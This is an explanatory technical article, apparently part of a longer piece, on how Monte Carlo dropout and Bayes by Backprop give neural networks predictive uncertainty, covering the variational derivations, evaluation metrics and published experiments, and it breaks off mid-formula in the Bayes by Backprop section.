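# Monte Carlo dropout and Bayes by Backprop as sources of predictive uncertainty in neural networks

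## Predictive uncertainty and the Bayesian calculation behind it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples. After ordinary training, each weight has one fixed value, and the network returns one answer for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. Predictive uncertainty is a measure of how far to trust each answer. Monte Carlo dropout and Bayes by Backprop obtain this measure by putting randomness into the weights at prediction time and running the network several times on the same input. They treat disagreement between the runs as a sign that the training data did not determine the answer. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell et al., 2015) introduced Bayes by Backprop, and *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani,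 2016) gave Monte Carlo dropout its Bayesian justification. Both methods approximate the same calculation from Bayesian statistics, which nobody can carry out exactly for a network of useful size.

### Softmax outputs and confidence

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

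$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_{k} \exp(z_k)}$$

Gal and Ghahramani regard it as an error to read a softmax value on a new input as the network's confidence. Training raises the softmax value of the correct class on the training examples, but the formula depends only on the differences between logits. If one of two logits exceeds the other by ten, its class gets a probability of 0.99995, whether or not any training example lay near the input.

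Figure 1 of "Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" illustrates the problem for two classes and one input variable. The training data cover only part of the input axis, but the fitted function, drawn as a solid curve, extends beyond them. At a point x\* far from the data, the curve's value is so large that the softmax assigns class 1 a probability of 1. A shaded band around the curve represents uncertainty about the function itself. Passing the whole band through the softmax, instead of only the curve, gives a spread of probabilities at x\*.

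As an invented example, suppose the gap between the logits at x\* is 10 under the fitted function, but 2 and −6 under two other functions that fit the training data equally well. The three probabilities for class 1 are then about 1.00, 0.88 and 0.002, and their average is 0.63. The fitted function alone is nearly certain of class 1, while the average favours it only slightly. The figure shows an idealised case, so it establishes that this can happen but not how often it happens in trained networks.

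### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. For example, a long record of earlier coin tosses does not help anyone predict the next one. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model, and more data can reduce it. For example, a visitor who does not know whether the village bakery opens on Sundays could find out by checking on a few Sundays.

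For a classifier, *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on jointly calibrating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, distinguishes the two using the true distribution of labels given the input. Someone who knew that distribution exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty, but would still have aleatoric uncertainty if the distribution spread its probability over several classes.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is useful but less solid than it looks. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) returns to the coin example. Given the coin's full physical state, a good enough calculation could predict the side it lands on better than chance, so the type of uncertainty would change even though the coin is the same. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point about models in general, since a richer model can explain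 as structure what a poorer one has to treat as noise. *JUCAL* also acknowledges that measuring additional features of the input can reduce aleatoric uncertainty in practice.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the other half of the definition, that epistemic uncertainty is whatever more training data would remove. Its proof constructs a noise-free uncertainty that no amount of data from the deployment distribution can reduce, but that a single observation of a different kind eliminates. For example, if a sealed box holds a coin with either two heads or two tails, photographs of the closed box cannot show which it is, but opening the box can. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends partly on which observations are available. The word "epistemic" also has competing definitions. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, contrasts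 accounts based on disagreement between plausible models with accounts based on how many models remain plausible, and shows that the two conflict on simple examples.

Monte Carlo dropout and Bayes by Backprop both measure uncertainty as disagreement between the predictions that one network design makes under different weight settings. The result therefore leaves out any ignorance that no weight setting can represent.

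### The posterior and the predictive integral

The Bayesian calculation treats the network as a probabilistic model that, given an input $x$ and weights $w$, assigns a probability $p(y \mid x, w)$ to each possible label $y$. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that the network with weights $w$ assigns to all the labels in the training data $D$. Ordinary training searches for weights that make it large. The prior $p(w)$ is how plausible each setting of the weights is before any data are seen, and a common choice is a normal distribution centred on zero. Blundell and colleagues point out that searching for the single most probable weights under such a prior is the same as training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

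Bayes' rule combines likelihood and prior into the posterior, the distribution over the weights once the training data have had their say:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw$$

A Bayesian prediction then uses every setting of the weights, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

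This predictive integral extends the earlier average over three functions to infinitely many networks. The averaged prediction stays concentrated when the networks that fit the data make similar predictions for an input, and spreads out when their predictions differ.

Blundell and colleagues explain two obstacles to computing this integral. First, it runs over every weight in the network, and there are very many weights. Even for a network of 521 weights, which is tiny by modern standards, a grid with ten trial values per weight would need 10⁵²¹ evaluations. Second, a network is a stack of non-linear layers, so the product of likelihood and prior has no convenient formula for its integral. $p(D)$ is hard to compute for the same reasons, so even the posterior density of a given setting of the weights can be computed only up to an unknown constant.

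### The variational answer

Variational inference replaces the integration problem with an optimisation problem. One chooses a family of simple distributions $q(w)$ that are easy to sample from, and searches the family for the member closest to the posterior. The yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a non-negative measure of how far one distribution is from another, which equals zero when they are the same. It looks as if computing this would require the very posterior that is out of reach. Writing $\mathbb{E}_q$ for an average over weights drawn from $q$, three lines show why it does not:

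$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)\big) &= \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(w) - \log p(w \mid D)\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(w) - \log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w)\big] + \log p(D) \\
&= \log p(D) - \Big\{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)\Big\}
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line applies Bayes' rule, and the third collects terms. Since $\log p(D)$ does not depend on $q$, increasing the expression in braces reduces the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. A KL divergence cannot be negative, so the last line implies that this expression never exceeds $\log p(D)$, the logarithm of the evidence. It is therefore called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its first term is larger when $q$ favors weights that explain the training labels, and its second lowers the bound as $q$ moves away from the prior.

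Maximising the ELBO finds the best member of the chosen family, which may still be a poor match for the posterior. The gap between the ELBO and $\log p(D)$ measures this mismatch, but it cannot be calculated from the ELBO alone because $\log p(D)$ is unknown.

Researchers applied this idea to neural networks long before either method existed. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, trained a mean and a variance for every weight. They minimized the total number of bits needed to send the weights and the network's errors, and used a "bits back" argument to show that the bits for the weights equal the KL divergence from the prior. (Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit Wallace with the coding scheme in 1990.) The calculation was exact only for networks with one hidden layer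 and linear outputs. On a test with 521 weights and 105 training cases, the method's squared error was 0.286 of that from guessing the mean, compared with 0.317 for well-tuned weight decay. However, Hinton and van Camp acknowledged that the shortest total message came from a useless solution with a relative error of about 1. In 2011 Graves, in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, attributed eighteen years of neglect to the difficulty of the integrals and replaced them with random samples of the weights. He could then train a speech network of 139,536 weights, where the phoneme error rate fell from 27.1 under maximum likelihood to 23.8, although fixed noise on the weights alone had reduced it to 25.4. But Graves removed the noise at test time and predicted with the single most probable weights, so the learned distribution guarded against overfitting but supplied no predictive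 uncertainty. Blundell and colleagues built directly on this work, with unbiased gradient estimates and a free choice of prior.

### Two reference answers

Researchers usually check approximations against two older techniques. One is the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. In regression, its posterior has an exact formula, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015) note in the appendix to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that the computation grows with the cube of the number of training examples. Gaussian processes are used for comparison partly because a network with one hidden layer and random weights becomes a Gaussian process when that layer is infinitely wide. Gal and Ghahramani warn, however, that the properties of that limit do not transfer easily to finite networks.

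Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples from the posterior itself. It simulates a particle moving through weight space under the gradient of the log posterior, then accepts or rejects the particle's final position. It does not force a simple shape on the posterior, but it is slow, so it is used more often as a reference for judging other methods than as a practical method. In 1993, Hinton and van Camp described Monte Carlo sampling as the closest practical method to the ideal Bayesian one, and pointed to Radford Neal's use of gradients to make it efficient.

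### Three tasks and their metrics

An uncertainty estimate can be good for one purpose and bad for another, and much confusion in the literature comes from failing to distinguish between purposes.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: among predictions with a probability of 0.8, about 80% should be right. The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by their top probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps with weights for the size of the bins:

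$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions fall in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is their accuracy and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ their average top probability. Lower is better.

To detect its own errors, a network should assign higher uncertainty to wrong predictions than to correct ones. Only the ranking matters. The usual metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which here equals the probability that a random error gets a higher uncertainty score than a random correct prediction, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network can be well calibrated and still be unable to detect its errors. If it is right 80% of the time and assigns 0.8 confidence to every prediction, its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC for errors is 0.5.

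Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs from a different source than the training data, such as a class the network never saw. AUROC can measure this too, with OOD inputs taking the place of errors. Many papers also report FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs.

Papers on Bayesian networks often report log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily, since a probability of 0.9 contributes −0.11 and a probability of 0.01 contributes −4.6. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that it mixes ranking with calibration, so a reader cannot tell from a better score which of the two improved.

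They also explain why unfamiliar inputs and errors need separate labels. A classifier that distinguishes apes from bears can correctly label an ape of a kind missing from its training set, even though that ape may count as an outlier. It can also mislabel an ordinary bear, which is not an outlier. In their experiments, no published method beat the plain softmax baselines across the whole range of failures, and the baselines lost their lead mainly on entirely new classes. So although a softmax value can be meaningless far from the data, as in the sketch with x\*, it can still rank mistakes well close to the data.

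Experiments support treating calibration, error ranking and OOD detection as separate abilities. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared eighteen methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, greatly improved calibration but ranked errors no better than the baseline. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes, was the best at spotting corrupted images but could not rank familiar images by how likely the network was to misclassify them. Its lead on corrupted images is somewhat suspect, because Mucsányi and colleagues had fitted it to corruptions of exactly the tested severity, and the lead vanished at the next higher severity. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examined 56 versions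 of one image network and found that calibration error did not reliably predict OOD detection. In *VOLTA* (2026), which proposes a competing method, Monte Carlo dropout had a higher AUROC for unfamiliar images than the proposed method, 0.84 against 0.80, but considerably worse calibration.

A familiar input can be ambiguous and produce high uncertainty, while an unfamiliar one can resemble a known class and produce low uncertainty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a detector based on a classifier's uncertainty will make some errors that no improvement in the uncertainty estimate can remove. They include better estimates of epistemic uncertainty among the remedies that fail.

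## How Monte Carlo dropout produces a predictive distribution

Monte Carlo dropout gets its random networks from dropout, a training technique that Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues presented in *Dropout* (2014) to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a large network to fit accidents of its training examples. At every training step, each hidden unit (one of the numbers that a layer passes to the next) is set to zero with a fixed probability, called the dropout rate. A mask is the list of ones and zeros that records which units stay on. A network with $n$ hidden units has $2^n$ possible masks, so training works on a different thinned network at almost every step. All the thinned networks share one set of weights.

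Ordinary dropout removes the randomness at prediction time by keeping all units on. It multiplies each weight by the probability of keeping its unit, so that the next layer receives signals of the same average size as in training. Many implementations get the same effect by scaling up the outputs of the kept units during training instead. Srivastava and colleagues treat the full network as a fast approximation to the average over all the thinned networks.

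### Random passes at prediction time

Monte Carlo dropout leaves training alone and changes only the prediction. The procedure is short:

1. Train the network with dropout and weight decay in the ordinary way.
2. Before predicting, switch every part of the network to its deterministic evaluation mode, except the dropout layers.
3. Run the input through the network $T$ times, drawing fresh masks for each pass, and store the $T$ outputs.
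4. Average the outputs to get the prediction. In classification, average the softmax probabilities.
5. Measure how far the outputs spread around their average to get the uncertainty.

Engineers still use this method. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) applies it to a network that replaces slow simulations of bumper beams in car crashes. The network has 25 dropout layers, each with its own learned dropout rate, and 50 passes per test case give a mean and a band of two standard deviations on either side.

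Gal and Ghahramani acknowledge that earlier work had already averaged several random passes and presented this as model averaging. They added a derivation that also lets the spread of the passes be interpreted as a measure of predictive uncertainty. The method doesn't change the trained network, so anyone who already has a network trained with dropout can use it.

Monte Carlo dropout needs $T$ forward passes per prediction instead of one. Gal and Ghahramani argue that the running time need not grow, because the passes can run at the same time. One way to do this is to copy the input $T$ times into a single batch, since dropout draws a separate mask for every row. But the computer still does $T$ times the work, so the running time stays the same only if the hardware has enough spare capacity.

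### A worked example with two hidden units

Suppose two hidden units contribute 3 and 2 to a network's output, which is therefore 5 without dropout. The dropout rate is 0.5, and the network doubles the contribution of any unit that stays on. There are four masks, each with a probability of one quarter:

| First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 |
| on | off | 6 |
| off | on | 4 |
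| on | on | 10 |

The mean of the four outputs is 5. Their squared distances from the mean are 25, 1, 1 and 25, so the variance is 13 and the standard deviation is about 3.6.

A real network has too many masks to list, so the method samples them. Four random passes through the small network might give 6, 10, 6 and 0, with a mean of 5.5 and a variance of 12.75. The typical error in the estimated mean is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of passes. It is about 1.1 after 10 passes, 0.36 after 100 and 0.11 after 1,000.

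For any number of units that feed a single sum, with contributions $a_j$ and a probability $p$ of keeping each unit, the variance is

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_j a_j^2$$

Doubling every contribution quadruples the variance. In the example, lowering the dropout rate from 0.5 to 0.1 while holding the weights fixed cuts the variance from 13 to about 1.4.

The full network of ordinary dropout also outputs 5 here, because the output is a plain sum. This agreement ends once a non-linear step follows. Suppose the next layer outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 5, and zero otherwise. The four masks then give 0, 1, 0 and 5, which average 1.5, while the full network gives 0. Ordinary dropout's shortcut is therefore only an approximation in a deep network, and in some networks it is a bad one.

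### Dropout training as variational inference

So far the spread is just a fact about thinned networks, and it is not obvious why it should say anything about a posterior. Gal and Ghahramani argue that dropout training already maximises an ELBO, for a particular choice of variational distribution. In their choice, the random weight matrix of layer $i$ is

$$W_i = M_i \,\mathrm{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{i,j} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_i)$$

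Here $M_i$ is the matrix of trained weights, $\mathrm{diag}(z_i)$ is a matrix with the mask on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and a Bernoulli variable equals 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise. Since $p_i$ is the probability of *keeping* a unit, the dropout rate is $1-p_i$. Many other papers use $p$ for the dropout rate instead.

Multiplying by the mask sets whole columns of $M_i$ to zero, and each column holds the weights leading out of one unit. Drawing weights from this distribution is therefore the same as running the network with dropout. The distribution needs no parameters beyond the trained weights. It is unusual in that each weight takes either its trained value or zero, and all the weights leading out of a unit become zero together.

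The first term of the ELBO, the average log-likelihood, splits into one average per training example, each over an astronomical number of masks. A single random mask for each example gives an unbiased estimate, meaning that its errors cancel on average, and dropout training does exactly this at every step. For regression, Gal and Ghahramani assume that each label equals the network's output plus normal noise with variance $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the model precision. The negative log-likelihood of example $n$ is then the familiar squared error, apart from a constant:

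$$-\log p(y_n \mid x_n, W) = \frac{\tau}{2}\,(y_n - \hat y_n)^2 + \text{const}$$

The KL term takes more work. The prior on each weight is a normal distribution centred on zero with variance $1/l^2$. The number $l$ is a length-scale that the user picks; a large $l$ favors small weights and smooth functions. Taken literally, the KL divergence from this prior is infinite, because the dropout distribution puts all its probability on isolated points and a normal distribution gives any single point a probability of zero. The appendix to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* gets around this by widening each point into a very narrow normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. In a layer with many units these narrow distributions hardly overlap, and the divergence becomes approximately

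$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\big) \approx \frac{p\,l^2}{2}\,\|M\|^2 + \text{terms without } M$$

where $\|M\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Minimising this over $M$ is weight decay. The terms without $M$ still grow without limit as $\sigma$ goes to zero, so Gal and Ghahramani stop at a value such as $10^{-33}$. At that width the noise disappears in the computer's rounding, and the logarithm of $\sigma$ is still a finite −76. This is the most delicate step of the derivation, and objections to it came later.

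Adding the two terms and dividing by $\tau N$, for $N$ training examples, gives the quantity to minimise:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{2}\,(y_n-\hat y_n)^2 + \frac{p\,l^2}{2\tau N}\,\|M\|^2$$

Ordinary dropout training minimises the same squared error plus $\lambda\|M\|^2$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. The two objectives coincide when $\lambda = pl^2/(2\tau N)$, or, solved for the precision,

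$$\tau = \frac{p\,l^2}{2N\lambda}$$

For classification, the softmax loss replaces the squared error and $\tau$ is 1.

The argument requires dropout before every layer of weights. Without it, a layer's weights are the same on every forward pass, so they add no variation to the predictions. Practitioners mostly applied dropout only near the end of a network, and Gal and Ghahramani describe such networks as a mixture of Bayesian layers and layers with weights fixed at their most probable values.

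### The link to a deep Gaussian process

Gal and Ghahramani state their result in terms of a deep Gaussian process, a model that feeds the output of one Gaussian process into the next. A Gaussian process needs a covariance function, which fixes how strongly the function's values at two inputs $x$ and $x'$ vary together. They choose one that looks like a layer of hidden units:

$$K(x,x') = \int p(w)\,p(b)\,s(w^\top x+b)\,s(w^\top x'+b)\,dw\,db$$

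Here $s$ is each unit's non-linear function, and $w$ and $b$ are random weights and a random offset. Replacing the integral with an average over finitely many random draws turns the process into a network with one hidden unit per draw and random weights into and out of each unit. Stacking such processes gives a deep network, and the dropout distribution serves as the approximate posterior over its weights.

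The paper's phrase "mathematically equivalent" therefore means equivalent to an approximation of the deep Gaussian process in which finitely many units replace the integral. For layers after the first, the appendix replaces the integral with a single draw.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*, derive the same objective without the Gaussian process, working directly with a network that has a prior on its weights. They do this because the operations of an image network may not have Gaussian process counterparts.

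### Predictive mean and variance

With $\hat y_t$ for the output of pass $t$, the predictive mean of a single-output regression network is the plain average of the passes:

$$\mathbb{E}[y] \approx \bar y = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t$$

The variance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[y] \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^{\,2} - \bar y^{\,2}$$

The term $1/\tau$ is the assumed variance of the label noise, which is aleatoric uncertainty and is the same for every input. The rest of the predictive variance is the variance of the outputs across passes, which is the method's estimate of epistemic uncertainty. In the two-unit example, the variance across passes is 13. If $\tau$ is 0.5, the noise adds 2, and the predictive variance is 15.

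The formula for $\tau$ makes the noise variance depend on settings that have little to do with noise. With 1,000 examples, a weight decay of 0.0001, a keep probability of 0.9 and a length-scale of 1, the precision is 4.5 and the noise variance is about 0.22. Doubling the weight decay doubles the noise variance, even though the data are the same. In their regression benchmarks, Gal and Ghahramani therefore searched for the $\tau$ that gave the best log-likelihood on held-out data, set the length-scale to 0.01 for most data sets, and used the formula to calculate the weight decay.

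Mean and variance do not exhaust the predictive distribution. In regression it is a mixture of $T$ normal distributions, one centred on the output of each pass, and the log-likelihood of a label $y$ uses the whole mixture:

$$\log p(y \mid x, D) \approx \log \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{N}\big(y;\ \hat y_t,\ \tau^{-1}\big)$$

If the noise is small, the distribution in the two-unit example has narrow peaks at 0, 4, 6 and 10, and almost no probability at its mean of 5. Gal and Ghahramani expect the distribution to have many peaks in real networks too, and say that the mean and variance describe only some of its properties.

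### The founding experiments

Gal and Ghahramani first examined uncertainty outside the training data. They fitted networks to about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii and predicted concentrations well past the training period. The networks had four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units and dropout rates of 0.1 or 0.2. Some used ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise, and some used tanh units, whose output lies between −1 and 1.

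None of the models continued the seasonal cycle. At a point far beyond the data, ordinary dropout predicted zero, the average of the normalised measurements, with no indication of uncertainty. A Gaussian process made a similarly poor prediction but put a wide band around it. With random passes, the ReLU network's band widened in the same way, but the tanh network's band stayed bounded and was so narrow that the figure shows eight standard deviations instead of two. The plots used 1,000 passes, although ten gave a reasonable estimate.

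The difference between ReLU and tanh fits the variance formula of the two-unit example. As an input moves away from the data, the contributions of ReLU units can keep growing, while those of tanh units level off. Gal and Ghahramani attribute the difference to the covariance functions that the two kinds of unit correspond to. In both explanations, much of the widening comes from the shape of the units rather than from a record of where the training data lay. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) later tested dropout on generated data and found a roughly constant spread where the uncertainty of a Gaussian process varied across inputs.

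The appendix repeats the exercise on a record of solar irradiance with segments removed. The dropout network and the Gaussian process both filled the gaps well and predicted greater uncertainty there, but the Gaussian process was underconfident and the dropout network overconfident. Gal and Ghahramani attribute the overconfidence to variational inference, which underestimates uncertainty unless the chosen family of distributions contains the true posterior.

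They also acknowledge that the uncertainty is not calibrated, because its scale depends on the data and on the type of unit. A standard deviation of 5 is high if nearly all other inputs to the same network get between 0.2 and 2, but low if they get between 10 and 15. They suggest ranking each new value against the uncertainties on the training set.

#### A rotated digit

For classification, Gal and Ghahramani trained LeNet, a small image network, on the MNIST handwritten digits, applying dropout only before the last layer, at a rate of 0.5. They then rotated an image of the digit 1 in twelve steps and ran each version through the network 100 times. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7.

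For the upright digit, the logits for class 1 were well above those for the other classes in all passes. Around the middle of the rotation, the ranges of logits for different classes overlapped, and the softmax value for a class could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1 depending on the dropout mask. A single pass could therefore classify the image as a 5 with near certainty, but comparing the passes showed that the label was unstable. The method is meant to reveal this instability, but one digit chosen for illustration does not establish how often an unfamiliar image would produce such a spread.

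#### Ten regression benchmarks

The quantitative test compared Monte Carlo dropout with two other methods on ten standard regression data sets, which ranged from 308 examples to more than 500,000. The other methods were Graves's variational method and probabilistic backpropagation, which maintains distributions over weights. The test used the same set-up as an earlier comparison by Hernández-Lobato and Adams, who developed probabilistic backpropagation. The dropout networks were small, with 50 hidden units and dropout rates of 0.05 or 0.005. Most results are averages over 20 random splits into training and test data. The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE), where lower is better, and the log-likelihood, where higher is better, for four of the ten data sets.

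| Data set | Measure | Graves | Probabilistic backpropagation | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | RMSE | 4.32 | 3.01 | 2.97 |
| | log-likelihood | −2.90 | −2.57 | −2.46 |
| Concrete strength | RMSE | 7.19 | 5.67 | 5.23 |
| | log-likelihood | −3.39 | −3.16 | −3.04 |
| Protein structure | RMSE | 4.84 | 4.73 | 4.36 |
| | log-likelihood | −2.99 | −2.97 | −2.89 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | RMSE | 6.89 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
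| | log-likelihood | −3.43 | −1.63 | −1.55 |

Dropout had the best log-likelihood on all ten datasets and the lowest or tied-lowest error on all but the yacht dataset. Gal and Ghahramani call the advantage significant, which fits the concrete and protein data better than the Boston housing data, where the errors of dropout and probabilistic backpropagation differ by 0.04 and each has a standard error of almost 0.2.

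They also repeated the Boston experiment with a dropout rate of zero. The error rose from 2.97 to 3.07 and the log-likelihood fell from −2.46 to −2.59, but the network still performed much better than Graves's method and about as well as probabilistic backpropagation. At least on this data set, much of the wide margin over Graves comes from a well-tuned small network rather than the random masks. Training for ten times as many passes through the data mattered about as much as dropout, lowering the error to 2.80 and raising the log-likelihood to −2.39.

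All test examples in these benchmarks came from the same source as the training examples. The benchmarks therefore test prediction quality on familiar inputs, but not the detection of unfamiliar ones.

#### A control task

The last experiment used the uncertainty to make decisions. A simulated agent with nine eyes and five possible actions moved through a two-dimensional world, collecting red circles for reward and avoiding green ones. Its network estimated the future reward of each action. The comparison agent explored by epsilon-greedy search, which usually takes the action with the highest estimated reward and otherwise picks one at random. The dropout agent used Thompson sampling. Before each move, it ran a single random pass through the network and took the action with the highest estimated reward in that pass. Such an agent varies its actions only where the passes disagree about which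 is best.

After the initial random moves, the dropout agent's average reward passed 1 within 25 batches of training, while the epsilon-greedy agent took 175. The dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches. Gal and Ghahramani attribute this to its continued random choices when the epsilon-greedy agent had almost stopped exploring. The experiment supports the claim that the dropout agent learns quickly early in training, but only in one simple environment and with one learning curve for each agent.

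### Convolutional networks

Most image networks contain convolutional layers, which slide small filters (kernels) across the image and apply the same weights at every position. In the mid-2010s, practitioners rarely used dropout in these layers because it hurt accuracy. Gal and Ghahramani traced the loss of accuracy to the prediction step. In their convolutional version, dropout follows every convolutional layer, just before the pooling step that summarises neighbouring positions, and each position gets its own random draw.

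Gal and Ghahramani trained LeNet this way on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network did very badly on both when it predicted with the ordinary shrunken weights, but the same trained network beat all the alternatives when they averaged 50 random passes instead. This is the same discrepancy as in the two-unit example, on a larger scale, and they suspect that the non-linear pooling step makes it worse.

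Networks that other researchers had designed for ordinary dropout improved less. On CIFAR-10, averaging 100 passes lowered the error of three such networks from 10.43% to 10.27%, from 9.37% to 9.32% and from 7.95% to 7.71%. For the third network, about 20 passes were enough for a clear improvement. Gal and Ghahramani saw no improvement on the much larger ImageNet, and they speculate that the extra regularisation matters less with so much data. With only 1,875 training digits, even the network with dropout in every layer overfitted. They attribute this to the crude two-valued distribution, which they accept because it adds no parameters.

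These experiments measured accuracy but did not test the uncertainty estimates. In *Bayesian SegNet*, Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla (2015) extended the convolutional version, using the random passes to produce both a class and an uncertainty for every pixel in a street or indoor scene. They report that averaging the passes also improved the labelling by 2–3% across several network designs, with larger gains on small data sets.

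### Skipping whole layers

The same recipe works with other sources of randomness in training. Many recent networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction $F_l(x_l)$ to their input $x_l$ instead of replacing it. Stochastic depth is a training technique that skips some of these corrections at random. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, keep the skipping on at prediction time:

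$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \frac{b_l}{p_l}\,F_l(x_l), \qquad b_l \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_l)$$

A single random variable now determines whether a whole block is kept or skipped, so the passes go through networks of different depths. When a block is skipped, its input still passes along the direct connection, so a network without such connections cannot use the method. Müller and colleagues justify it with a version of the dropout derivation, but more cautiously. They call the KL divergence between a discrete distribution and a continuous prior ill-posed, and describe training with weight decay as a practical proxy for maximising the ELBO.

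A comparison of stochastic depth with Monte Carlo dropout covered three networks that locate and label objects in photographs. With each method in its best configuration for YOLOv8x, one of the three networks, dropout was slightly more accurate (mean average precision of 0.505 against 0.496), but stochastic depth had the lower calibration error (0.035 against 0.060). Stochastic depth also ranked errors better, scoring 0.778 against 0.668 on a measure of how accurate the remaining detections are as the most uncertain ones are discarded. In Faster R-CNN, an older design, however, dropout had the lower calibration error.

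Part of the gap between dropout and stochastic depth in YOLOv8x probably comes from which layers were randomized. The best dropout configuration randomized the last 15 layers at a rate of 0.20, and the best stochastic-depth configuration randomized the first 15 at a rate of 0.05. The supplement to *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* has averages for matched placements. When only the last eligible layer was randomized, the ranking scores were 0.824 for dropout and 0.826 for stochastic depth, and the calibration errors were equal. When only the first eligible layer was randomized, stochastic depth still ranked better, scoring 0.789 to dropout's 0.725.

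Average uncertainty rose only slightly with either method when the images changed from ordinary photographs to tattoos of the same kinds of object. With stochastic depth, YOLOv8x's precision fell from 0.491 to 0.148, while its average uncertainty rose from 0.0091 to 0.0110. The figures for dropout were nearly the same.

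## How Bayes by Backprop learns a distribution for every weight

With Monte Carlo dropout, the user sets the amount of randomness by choosing a dropout rate, and training finds weights that work at that rate. Bayes by Backprop learns the amount of randomness too, by giving each weight its own standard deviation, which gradient descent adjusts together with the weight's mean. Blundell and colleagues describe this as training an infinite ensemble of networks using only twice as many parameters as a single network.

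### A mean and a standard deviation for every weight

The variational distribution is usually a mean-field Gaussian. Every weight $w_j$ has a normal distribution with its own mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, independent of all the other weights:

$$q(w \mid \theta) = \prod_j \mathcal{N}\big(w_j;\ \mu_j,\ \sigma_j^2\big)$$

Because $q$ treats the weights as independent, it needs only two numbers per weight. A normal distribution with correlations would need an extra number for every pair of weights, which comes to almost three trillion for a network of 2.4 million weights. But with independent weights, $q$ cannot represent cases where the data make the likely values of one weight depend on the value of another.

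A standard deviation has to be positive, but a gradient step could make it negative. Blundell and colleagues therefore train a number $\rho$ that can take any value, and compute

$$\sigma = \log\big(1+\exp(\rho)\big)$$

For example, $\rho=-5$ gives a standard deviation of 0.0067, $\rho=0$ gives 0.69 and $\rho=5$ gives 5.007. The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the trainable numbers, which are the $\mu$ and $\rho$ of every weight.

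### The training objective

Training minimises the negative ELBO:

$$\mathcal{F}(D,\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w\mid\theta)\,\|\,p(w)\big) - \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big]$$

Blundell and colleagues call the KL term the complexity cost and the other term the likelihood cost. If the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma_p$, the complexity cost of one weight is

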